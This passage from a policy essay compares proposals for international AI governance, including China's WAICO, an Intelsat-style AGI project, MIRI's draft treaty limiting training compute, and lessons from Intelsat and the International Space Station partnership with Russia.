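WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. But the Syrian news agency SANA reported that Pakistan's foreign minister told his country's Senate that about 50 countries had joined, and that he expected the board to meet for the first time in mid-December. Members have already met in Beijing for what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish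 specialized department on AI ethics* calls the organisation's first summit.

Xi Jinping presents WAICO as an answer to the needs of developing countries. In his speech at the Shanghai conference, he offered them 5,000 places in AI training and seminars. InfoCom reports that he also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above others'. He was clearly criticizing the American restrictions on chips.

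At the Beijing summit, an Iranian official called for every country to have fair, non-discriminatory and affordable access to AI models, infrastructure and computing power, which goes far beyond training. That would amount to a right of access, which would be very valuable to a country under sanctions. According to the Russian news agency Tatar-inform, the organisation's aims include making AI technology and services more accessible. But this doesn't oblige China to supply chips to anyone, and its known offers so far are more modest.

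China also acts partly in its own interest. Zhang, who describes the Chinese approach sympathetically, says that China is not indifferent to security or technological leverage. Turbov points out that a forum's host can shape its agenda and decide whose concerns are heard, and China has that advantage because it hosts WAICO's headquarters.

Before the November APEC summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote an article for the People's Daily inviting the United States to join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that WAICO is widely seen as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect AI and chip supply chains from China. WAICO's 38 founding members are about a fifth of the world's states. It is open to every country in principle, but it could still become the centre of one bloc while Pax Silica becomes the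 centre of another.

The United Nations has a better claim to represent the whole world. It has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the rules. The panel can give small countries the same evidence about dangers that large ones have, and the dialogue lets them object before others decide. Neither provides chips or obliges powerful states to listen. Guterres seems to regard WAICO as compatible with the UN's work, since he attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023.

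### Slowness, cheating and double standards

Large organisations are usually slow, and AI changes within months, so Turbov proposes many overlapping forums instead of one world body. If a quarrel blocks one, work can continue in another. He doesn't expect the forums to adopt identical rules. To keep AI decisions accountable, for example, APEC countries rely on officials who authorise the use of AI, while ASEAN wants governments to tell citizens when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov wants countries to accept each other's methods if they protect people equally well.

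Including every country could work for medicine, farming or schools, where countries can cooperate at different speeds. It would be harder for a limit on the most dangerous AI, because a developer could move to whichever country had the weakest rule. All countries would have to accept much the same limit at much the same time, which is what large bodies are worst at.

Members can also cheat by secretly continuing development while enjoying the safety that comes from everyone else's restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that cooperation doesn't require trust if states can check compliance and punish violations. Frontier AI may continue to need large clusters of computers, which are relatively easy to monitor.

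Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that more efficient algorithms could make monitoring harder. The same advances would put dangerous AI within reach of more countries, so the need for a universal agreement could grow as inspectors became less able to enforce it. They also admit that there are few concrete proposals for punishing countries that break the agreement. They mention severe economic sanctions, which would in effect make good conduct a condition of membership.

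Inspections also create a risk of spying, because an inspector who checks how a company trains its models may learn how to copy them. Researchers are looking for ways to check whether a state is complying while revealing as little else as possible. The extra risk may be smaller than it seems, because a rival whose scientists are excluded can still use hackers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe that companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. Still, working alongside a company's engineers could teach a rival things it could not learn from stolen files, such as which experiments failed and why.

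China objects to American restrictions but also restricts its own exports, notably rare earths. This gives other countries reason to doubt that China would keep sharing a technology once withholding it became more useful, though the argument for inclusion could be right even if its most powerful advocate doesn't live up to it. Giving WAICO's members a guaranteed share of China's best chips while Chinese companies were short of them would be much stronger evidence that China is sincere than training 5,000 people, which costs it very little.

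## The case for a club that admits members on conditions

Supporters of a club start with the conditions for membership and try to make joining better than staying out, whereas supporters of including everyone would add conditions mainly to stop cheating.

If a country expects a benefit of 10 from building its own AI and 7 from joining a club that forbids this, it will stay out. The club can make membership more attractive by offering votes, profits or cheap access, or make staying out less attractive by refusing to sell chips to outsiders. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly takes the first approach, promising the peaceful uses of nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons. Some AI researchers prefer a less familiar model, the satellite organisation Intelsat.

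### A network the United States could have built alone

In the early 1960s the United States had the money and technology to build a global satellite network alone, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by Forethought, a research group that works on advanced AI. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build it. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any other country had signed an agreement. The government had also committed to a joint system before consulting its allies and under little pressure from them.

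The Soviet Union was winning the space race, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites and wanted a quick victory. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, John F. Kennedy asked his aides how to win the race, and a global satellite system was one of the answers he accepted.

The second reason was that Washington wanted influence in developing countries to keep them from becoming communist, and a network that one superpower imposed on everyone would have been poor propaganda.

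The third was AT&T, which carried almost all the international calls that Americans made. It planned a network of medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations. Because most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anyone else. The government preferred satellites that stay above one point on the Earth because they work with simpler, cheaper ground stations. Its armed forces also wanted these satellites.

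The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their soil, and it needed radio frequencies allotted by an international body in which each country had one vote. Washington could have built the satellites alone, but a network that other countries resented or refused to connect to would have been worth much less to it.

The United States kept the negotiations small. Its officials avoided the United Nations because they feared the Soviet Union would stall and developing countries would demand one vote each. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms. Washington insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance them.

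The first governments signed the *Agreement Establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Tractatenblad, 1966) on 20 August 1964. Its preamble recalled a UN principle that satellite communications should be available to all nations "on a global and non-discriminatory basis". A few rich countries wrote the rules, but many others later joined. The parties listed in the *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II* (UK Parliament) include Algeria, Ghana, India and Indonesia.

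Intelsat's members invested in the system and paid to use it. In return they got satellite service, a share of the profits, and free access to all inventions and technical data. They could also win contracts in proportion to their investment if their price and quality were competitive. Intelsat therefore shared technology as well as benefits, though the armed forces kept their classified satellites outside it.

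### How a vote worked

Votes depended on how much each country would use the system, which negotiators estimated from its telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members would dilute everyone's share, but the agreement guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, so the other members could not outvote it.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the vote from other members as well as the American votes. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches.

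Suppose that in 1965 the United States wants to award a satellite contract and every European member objects. Canada, Japan and Australia side with Washington, and their 8.5% of the vote brings the American 60.1% up to 68.6%. The proposal needs 72.6%, which is 12.5 points more than the American share, so the United States has to win over some of the Europeans, perhaps by giving a European company part of the work.

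If the proposal fails, its supporters can wait 60 days, after which it needs only 68.6%. It has exactly that much, so it passes even if all of Europe opposes it, but it fails if Japan changes sides. The Europeans can never pass a proposal over American opposition, because all members other than the United States together hold only 39.9%.

Europe could thus delay some decisions but not block them forever. The United States could block any decision but needed the support of at least a few other members to pass one. Forethought notes that the members made most decisions unanimously. That might mean the voting rules hardly mattered, or that the United States avoided proposals it expected to lose.

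### What the partners gained later

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The interim agreement required new negotiations, and everyone expected the American technological lead to have shrunk by then. The United States was willing to give up influence later in exchange for speed and control at the start, when the members would choose the type of satellite.

The negotiations began in 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, no matter how much the country used the system. COMSAT lost management of the network after a transition that ended in 1979. Members could also set up regional systems, which the interim agreement had forbidden. According to a tenth-anniversary history by COMSAT, 54 nations approved the new arrangements.

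By then the network had largely done what the US government wanted. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade.

Poorer countries also gained from Intelsat's rule against charging different customers different prices. When competition later forced Intelsat to charge less in rich countries, it had to charge less in developing countries too, where Forethought believes prices would otherwise have been much higher. The rule may have made Intelsat less useful to its richest members, who no longer supported it by the end of the century. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

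Intelsat is good evidence that a leader can share control with its allies and still get most of what it wants, but much weaker evidence about rivals. The Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it remained small. But the Soviets were behind in this technology, and most of their long-distance communications were domestic, so they had little reason to compete.

The allies also had no alternative to Intelsat. From 1965 the United States prohibited launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from its territory, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. China can now build AI models only months behind American ones, so a club would have to offer it far more than Intelsat offered the allies, or threaten it with far worse consequences.

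### A club to build AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". He describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that giving other countries influence over only a few decisions would provide most of the benefits of an international project, which is the plan's central idea. The United States would run everything else.

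The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would pay for much larger training runs than would otherwise happen. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval.

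The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote.

Washington could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. MacAskill wants major decisions, such as when to release a model and what goals to give it, to require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Until another country buys part of the last 23%, the United States has 52 of the other 77 points, or 67.5%, so it can meet the first requirement alone, which makes the second more important. Sales to companies wouldn't change this, because companies can't vote.

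The draft treaty accompanying the plan omits the requirement for the founders' consent, so Washington could at first make even major decisions alone. With that requirement, it would need at least five of the other eight. Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring allied votes in addition to American ones, however many votes the Americans had.

The other founders would also have physical safeguards, meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds, which a voting rule could hardly do. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

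MacAskill suggests that the United States might accept such limits in exchange for shared costs, access to foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. American allies also have leverage that Europe lacked in 1964. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Such leverage might get the allies better terms, but Forethought expects it could also slow the negotiations.

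### A club to hold back superintelligence

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has nearly the opposite purpose. It was written by four people who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. They want to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades.

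| | Intelsat for AGI | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | The United States and eight other democracies | The United States and China |
| What members give up | Frontier training outside the joint project | All large training runs, and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable |
| Size of training run that triggers the main limit | 10²⁷ operations, unless the project approves | 10²⁴ operations |
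| What members get | Profits, votes and the right to buy frontier chips | The right to own and use AI chips under supervision |
| Countries outside | Access and income if they stop frontier training, otherwise no trade in AI | No AI chips, then sanctions and, as a last resort, attack |

The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train a model. MIRI's limit is a thousand times lower than MacAskill's, and lower than the amount DeepSeek used for a model it released in 2024. Smaller training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² would need no approval, and people could keep using most existing models.

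Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into places that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared group of chips just under the limit therefore couldn't easily train a forbidden model.

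The treaty also restricts research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, training a model equal to today's would take 1/27 of the computing power after three years. To check that researchers had stopped restricted work, governments would interview them, keep track of where they worked and protect whistleblowers.

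### Could China join a club that America leads?

In principle, Intelsat for AGI is a club that admits members on conditions, because China could qualify for it. MacAskill leaves China out of the founders because he assumes the United States wouldn't accept it, but he would invite it to join later. He even leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make China more likely to join.

China could also get some of the benefits without joining. If it stopped training frontier models and stopped attacking members, it would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the income and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. These conditions are less demanding than those of Amodei's entente, which would require China to give up competing with democracies.

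Joining would still be a large concession for China, which would have to give up its own frontier AI and depend on a project that the United States mostly controlled. The members would decide whether China was in good standing. They could also vote to refuse a country that was willing to invest and obey the rules. If they did this to China, it would have no way to join, despite the invitation.

The plan could also alarm China before it had decided whether to join. MacAskill suggests training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be, to put the project decisively ahead. He admits this would speed up AI development. He would accept earlier AGI in return for the ability to pause at dangerous moments, but China would see the faster development long before any pause.

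MacAskill acknowledges that a project led by the United Nations would be more likely to include China, and so less likely to lead to racing or conflict. He still prefers a club of democracies because he thinks it is more feasible, would make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and couldn't be blocked in the Security Council. He mainly argues that the club would be better than the United States building AGI alone, which is much easier to show than that it would be better than a UN-led project.

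### Checks that may not exist yet

MIRI would put China on the council from the start, which avoids the problem of leaving out a rival. But two governments that distrust each other would then each have to be sure that the other wasn't cheating.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware, including MIRI's. They divide the work into three tasks: making sure known data centres obey the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to be feasible, because inspectors can cut the power to a data centre as a last resort, and because so few companies can make advanced chips that governments could track each chip from the factory.

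Hidden chips are harder to track. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that satellites can spot. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after a better search. They say nobody could completely rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if a government were deliberately hiding them.

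That matters much more for MIRI's limit than for MacAskill's. If 10,000 hidden H100s worked as efficiently as the 16 in the earlier example, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day. They would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷, though 100,000 H100s could do it in about four months. A higher limit is easier to enforce, but it allows models that are more dangerous. MacAskill also requires countries to show that they are obeying his limit, but he doesn't explain how inspectors would check.

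MIRI's researchers admit that ruling out a secret project is hard. They would rely on American and Chinese spies and on whistleblowers, whom other countries would offer asylum. They also argue for acting soon, because governments probably don't have large secret AI facilities yet. If tracking of new chips worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden older chips only once, at the beginning.

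A weakness of the proposed treaty is that the council must approve each surprise inspection unanimously, so China could veto an inspection of a suspected Chinese site, and the United States could do the same at home. The treaty would still let a country act on other credible evidence, first with measures such as sanctions and eventually with sabotage or military strikes. But a threat to bomb a data centre is much less believable, and much more dangerous, when the data centre belongs to a country with nuclear weapons.

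A country could also leave openly, but it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear treaty shows that such terms may not stop a determined government. MIRI suggests, but doesn't include in its draft, giving each superpower switches that could permanently disable the other's chips. It cites an estimate that secure monitoring devices inside chips are two to five years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly describes such controls as "technically feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice".

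*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a formal model of a pause between two rivals. It finds that cooperation can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than the pause is worth to the country that gains less from it. If the pause is worth 10 to one country and 6 to the other, monitoring that costs 8 is too expensive, even though the first country would be willing to pay for it.

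A pause becomes harder to enforce over time. The frontier stands still but computing power keeps growing, so a cheat can catch up faster each year. Suppose a secret project would need twelve months to reach the frontier, and the other country would need eight to discover it and respond. If the cheat's computing power doubles, the project might need only six months, and the response would come too late. MIRI's draft is meant to slow this growth by letting the council limit chip production and by banning research into better chips.

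### Why would rivals sign?

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals have often joined forces against a worse danger. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, Britain and the United States fought Germany alongside the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. The paper doesn't claim that Washington or Beijing is ready to sign an agreement.

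They think these alliances are a better guide than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a few powers keep their weapons and tries to stop everyone else from getting them. The treaty they propose would stop the strongest countries too.

The comparison depends on leaders seeing the danger in time. Britain could see German bombers, and the Nationalists could see the Japanese army. MIRI concedes that the threat from AI is less clear and doesn't come from a hostile state. Wartime allies can also see whether their partners are fighting, while a country that secretly kept developing AI might look just like one that had stopped.

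MIRI expects the danger to become clearer and would start with smaller steps, such as emergency hotlines between the two governments and sharing the locations of large data centres. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to explore resembles such a hotline. Governments could use it to report an accident without having to prove anything. Sharing the locations of data centres would be harder, because each government would have to decide whether to believe the other's list.

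## What bringing Russia into the International Space Station achieved

Anyone who wants to bring China into an AI project, with or without conditions, hopes that membership will change how China behaves. The International Space Station, which includes Russia, is the longest test of whether this works. American and Russian crews have lived on it together since November 2000, including during Russia's wars in Georgia and Ukraine.

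### The bargain of 1993

Before 1993, Russia had agreed to sell India advanced rocket engines and the technology and know-how behind them. The United States objected to the transfer of know-how, which India could also have used to build long-range missiles, but not to the sale of the engines themselves. It wanted Russia to change the contract and follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), guidelines that governments use to limit exports of missile technology.

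Russia said changing the contract would cost it $400 million. In *Space Stations*, a briefing for Congress, Smith (2005) notes that the agreement to bring Russia into the station included a payment of the same amount. She thinks the MTCR was a primary motive for inviting Russia. Vice President Al Gore announced on 2 September 1993 both that Russia would join the station and that it would abide by the MTCR, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008). Russia formally joined the MTCR in 1995.

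The money bought work that was useful to NASA. GAO's *Space Station* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors (now the Government Accountability Office), shows that about $335 million was for work on Mir, Russia's existing space station, where NASA wanted to practise for the new one, and the other $65 million was for design and planning. By 1998, NASA had paid Russia about $800 million for station work.

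The United States also paid because the Clinton administration wanted to help Russia's aerospace industry move from military to civilian work, according to the House Committee on Science's *U.S.–Russian Cooperation in Space* (2004), the record of a hearing. Engineers with jobs on the space station had less reason to sell their skills to countries that wanted missiles.

NASA could have used Russian hardware without making Russia a partner. Its previous design, Alpha, already included a propulsion module and Soyuz capsules as lifeboats, which NASA planned to buy from Russia. Compared with buying the hardware, partnership offered mainly political benefits, though NASA claimed it would also save time and money.

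The Indian part of the bargain seems to have worked. Russia supplied engines but withheld the know-how, so India had to develop its own version, which first put a satellite into orbit in January 2014. Technical difficulties probably explain much of that delay, but the know-how would have helped.

### How the partners share a station

In January 1998 the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries signed the agreement that governs the station. Each partner registers the modules it provides and keeps legal jurisdiction over them and over its own citizens on board. Under patent law, an invention made in the Japanese laboratory counts as made in Japan.

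A Russian factory built Zarya, the station's first module, but the United States owns it because NASA paid for it. Zvezda, which contains the crew's living quarters, was the first module Russia had to pay for itself.

Apart from the payments to Russia, the partners mostly barter. Europe agreed to build two connecting modules for NASA, and in return NASA would launch Europe's laboratory and provide other services. In 1996 Russia promised to provide 11 successive Soyuz capsules as lifeboats for American crews. Promises like these are easy to check because everyone can see whether a capsule has arrived.

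The partners' modules have to fit together, but their builders don't have to share everything they know. To dock an American module with Zvezda, NASA's engineers would need to know the shape of the docking ring, the voltage of the power supply and the commands that the two computers will exchange, but not how to make Zvezda's engines. Under the 1998 agreement, partners normally exchange data about interfaces and safety without restriction. They hand over detailed design and manufacturing data only if the work requires it, and they can limit how the receiver uses it.

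Some know-how still passed between the American and Russian space programs. Seven American astronauts lived on Mir between 1995 and 1998, which was valuable to NASA because it had not run a station of its own since the 1970s. GAO's *Space Station* (1999) reports that NASA also spent two years examining more than 265 Russian standards and documents before deciding that the key ones were acceptable.

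Although the American and Russian modules were separate, they shared risks. GAO gives the example of debris, which can travel fast enough to puncture a module. If the American and Russian parts each have a 90% chance of escaping a puncture over ten years, the whole station has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9). If the Russian part had only an 80% chance, the station's chance would fall to 72%, even with no change to the American part. The Russian module Zvezda did not meet the required standard. NASA planned to launch it anyway, because so much else depended on having it in orbit, and to add shielding about three and a half years later.

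The station's Russian and American halves also depend on each other. Russian engines and Progress cargo ships push the station back up when it sinks, while American solar panels supply most of the electricity. At least one person from each country must always be on board to operate the two halves, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*, from the news site SpacePolicyOnline.com.

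### Did Russia save NASA money?

The Clinton administration first said that Russian participation would bring the station into service two years earlier and save $4 billion. It later reduced these estimates to one year and $2 billion. In April 1994 NASA told Congress the savings would be $1.5 billion, though its officials kept using the $2 billion figure.

GAO examined the $2 billion that summer. NASA expected $1.6 billion of it to come from completing the station 15 months sooner. The cost of running the station during those months would then no longer count as part of the cost of completing it, although somebody would still have to pay it. Completing the station sooner would also require more money at the start, which was supposed to come from Russian hardware that NASA no longer had to buy. GAO found no such savings:

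| Effect of Russian participation | Change in NASA's costs |
|---|---|
| Savings within the station program | –$0.5 billion |
| Extra work within the station program | +$0.9 billion |
| Contract with the Russian Space Agency | +$0.4 billion |
| Two more shuttle flights | +$0.75 billion |
| Changes to the shuttle for a new orbit | at least +$0.19 billion |
| More flights to Mir, and shorter launch windows | +$0.05 to $0.06 billion |
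| Total | about +$1.8 billion |

The station needed the new orbit because Russia launches from much farther north than Florida. The orbit was tilted at 51.6 degrees to the equator instead of 28.8, and the shuttle could carry about 13,000 pounds less to it. NASA therefore had to improve the shuttle to lift the loads it had already planned.

NASA disputed the cost of the extra flights. GAO used the average cost of a shuttle flight, $373 million, while NASA counted only the fuel and other supplies for one more flight, about $40 million. Even with NASA's lower figure, Russia's membership cost the United States a total of about $1.1 billion. That is close to the $1 billion a NASA official conceded in 1998 that having Russia as a partner had added.

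Delays made this worse. Russia's government did not give its space agency enough money to finish the Zvezda module on time, and by 1997 it was eight months behind schedule. GAO told Congress in *Space Station* (1997) that the delay had already cost NASA at least several hundred million dollars. Zvezda launched in July 2000, more than two years late.

In 1999 NASA estimated that protecting the station in case Russia failed to do its part would cost about $1.2 billion. This included $261 million for a temporary American control module and changes to Zarya, in case Zvezda was delayed further. Another $730 million was to give the United States its own way to do the work of the Progress ships, including $540 million for a propulsion module. The rest was money for Russia itself: $60 million that NASA had paid in 1998 and $100 million it planned to pay in 1999.

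In return for the $60 million, NASA received storage space and 4,000 hours of cosmonauts' time for American research. But NASA also took $110 million from the station's research budget to help pay for the protection plan, and postponed some experiments as a result.

NASA didn't spend all of the estimated $1.2 billion. George W. Bush's administration cancelled the propulsion module in 2001. Russia was only one cause of the station's rising cost. The estimate for building it grew from $17.4 billion in 1993 to at least $24.1 billion in 2000, and by 1999 Boeing, the main American contractor, expected to exceed its budget by $986 million.

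### The promise about missiles

Russia had joined the MTCR, but Russian missile technology kept reaching Iran. In 1996 reports appeared that Russian organizations were giving Iran training, materials, guidance systems and rocket engine technology. In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld concluded that Russian help had greatly accelerated Iran's missile program. Iran tested a medium-range missile, the Shahab-3, that summer.

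Clinton vetoed a bill that would have forced him to punish countries that spread missile technology to Iran, but he imposed sanctions on seven Russian organizations himself. Congress was not satisfied, and the House voted 419–0 and the Senate 98–0 for the Iran Nonproliferation Act, which became law in March 2000 and stopped most American payments to Russia for the space station. To lift the ban, the president had to determine that Russia opposed the spread of such weapons to Iran and was making a sustained effort to prevent it. He also had to determine that Russia's space agency, and every organization under it, had made no such transfers to Iran for at least a year. Neither Clinton nor Bush made these determinations.

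It is unclear how far Russia's space industry was involved. Smith reports that the ten Russian organizations the administration eventually sanctioned did not include the space agency or any major contractor on the station. But the chairman of the House Science Committee said in 1999 that parts of the agency were violating the MTCR. The station's contractors may have behaved better than other companies because they had more to lose, or the administration may have been unwilling to punish a partner it needed.

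The bargain gave Russia's space agency a reason to be careful, but the agency did not control every factory and institute that had missile technology to sell. The Russian state either could not stop these sales or did not try hard enough. In a report covering 2006, American intelligence agencies still said that Russian organizations had supplied missile goods and know-how to China, Iran, India and North Korea.

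Russia became more helpful over Iran's nuclear program after 2003. It insisted on international safeguards for the reactor it was building there and required Iran to return the spent fuel. Because this change followed the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear work, it is hard to attribute to Russia's inclusion in the space station.

### When only Russia could carry the crew

When Russia joined, Congress said that its participation "should enhance and not enable" the station, meaning that Russia should improve the station but not be essential to it. Smith points out that the station as designed depended on Russia for its lifeboats, its living quarters and the means of staying in orbit.

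That dependence saved the station in 2003. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in February, killing its crew, NASA grounded the other shuttles for more than two years. Russia carried American astronauts on Soyuz and delivered supplies on Progress, at no charge to NASA. These flights were barely enough to keep the station running. The partners cut the crew from three to two, and in late 2004 the crew had to eat less because food was running short. If the Progress that arrived that December had failed to dock, the crew would have had to come home.

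Without Russian ships, an American station would have been empty for those two years. If NASA had bought Soyuz capsules under contract, as it would have for Alpha, the station might have kept its crew, but Russia would have had less reason to fly for free when its own budget was short.

The dependence also weakened the Iran law. Russia's obligation to provide lifeboats for American crews would end in April 2006, and it wanted payment after that. The president still could not say that Russia had stopped helping Iran, so in 2005 Congress exempted station payments until 2012. It also added Syria to the countries the law covered, reportedly to make up for being softer on Russia.

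The United States planned to retire the shuttle in 2010 and had nothing to replace it. A Soyuz takes three years to build, so in 2008 NASA had to order the ones it would need in 2012. Russia went to war with Georgia that August, but Congress still extended the exemption to July 2016, and Bush signed the extension on 30 September. A later extension lasted until 2020.

Between the last shuttle flight in 2011 and the first SpaceX crew flight in 2020, Soyuz was the only way for astronauts to reach the station. By the end of that period, Russia charged NASA roughly four times as much per seat as it had in 2006. The United States caused much of this dependence by cancelling its own station lifeboat in 2001 and retiring the shuttle before a replacement was ready. A country can include a rival in a project without relying on it so heavily, but only if it keeps paying for an alternative it may never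 use.

### Crimea, a shattered satellite and Ukraine

When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but made an exception for the station. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for space, suggested that the Americans could use a trampoline to get there, but Russian Soyuz spacecraft kept carrying American astronauts to the station.

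In November 2021 Russia tested a missile on one of its own dead satellites, breaking it into more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. The seven people on the station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their capsules in case of a collision. Having its own cosmonauts aboard didn't stop Russia from carrying out the test.

One of those cosmonauts, Pyotr Dubrov, was still on board when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Five weeks later he returned to Earth in a Soyuz with Mark Vande Hei, an American who had spent almost a year in orbit with him.

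In July 2022, during the war in Ukraine, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats without payment, with a Russian flying on an American ship and an American on a Soyuz. Kommersant's *«Роскосмос» и NASA в четвертый раз продлили перекрестные полеты на МКС* explains that this keeps at least one person from each country on board in an emergency. If a fault grounded every Soyuz, for example, a Russian could still arrive on an American ship to operate the Russian segment.

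Cooperation beyond the station did not last. Isachenkov (2026), in *NASA chief visits Russia's space launchpad for U.S.-Russian crew launch*, reports that plans for Russia to take part in NASA's lunar program failed. Russia is now working on a lunar mission with China, which has never been a partner in the station.

The station partnership was working fairly well in late 2026. In July the head of NASA visited the Russian launch site at Baikonur, the first such visit in eight years, and Russia agreed to keep the station operating until 2030, two years longer than it had previously promised. Vedomosti's *Баканов: Россия и США продлят эксплуатацию МКС до 2030 года* (2026) says that the Americans asked for the extra time. Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026) reports that the two sides also extended their exchange of seats to 2030, which NASA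 confirmed in November.

On 4 October Dubrov, on his second mission, took command of the station from the American astronaut Jessica Meir. He called the station an excellent symbol of international cooperation, according to Russian state media's coverage of the ceremony (Sputnik, *Russian Cosmonaut Pyotr Dubrov Assumes Command of International Space Station*, 2026).

The partners still have disputes, including one over air that has leaked for years from a tunnel at the end of the Russian half. In June 2026, five of the seven crew members had to shelter in an American capsule while the other two prepared for repairs. SpacePolicyOnline.com reports that NASA and Roscosmos disagree about how serious the leaks are. Each country controls its own modules, so NASA cannot order the repair it would prefer.

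The two governments have also worked out a joint program to stop flying the station in late 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Mynet's *Rusya ve ABD'nin, ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı* reports that a Russian deputy prime minister has since mentioned talks about continuing to 2032. Russia is building its own station in the meantime. The two countries have discussed common technical standards for their future stations, which would require much less trust than sharing one.

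### Did membership change Russia?

Russia was mostly a reliable partner inside the project once it could afford to be, though it behaved very differently elsewhere. After Zvezda's launch, it provided the Soyuz and Progress ships it had promised, including when the Americans could not reach the station themselves.

Mutual dependence explains better than trust why the United States and Russia kept cooperating on the station while their plans for the Moon collapsed after 2022. If either country left the station, both might lose it, whereas either could withdraw from the lunar plans and carry on alone or with another partner. Trust built up in space should also have helped the lunar plans.

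Russia's promise about missile technology is a fairer test of the partnership than whether it prevented a war, which was not the Clinton administration's main justification for it. Russia's record on that promise is mixed, because it changed the Indian contract but did not stop the sales to Iran.

Nobody knows how much more Russia would have sold if it had been left out of the station. Some engineers who worked on the station might otherwise have gone to Tehran. NASA paid Russia roughly $800 million, a little over 2% of the $35 billion that Congress had provided for the station by 2005, so keeping even a few missile experts at home might have justified the payment. But the hearing record that describes this aim also shows how uncertain the result was. The subcommittee's chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, complained that American space money had ended up in the hands of Russian officials. NASA said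 it had found no evidence that Russia misused its 1998 payment, though GAO did not check this independently.

### How AI differs from a space station

Being first mattered little to the partners in the space station. The Soviet Union had launched the first station in 1971, and neither side expected the next one to give it power over the other. Russia could therefore join without giving up a prize. It also had little reason to cheat, because a secret second station would have been expensive and would not have won it a war. To join a shared AI project, China would have to give up the chance to be first with a technology that many people in Washington, and perhaps in Beijing, expect to be decisive.

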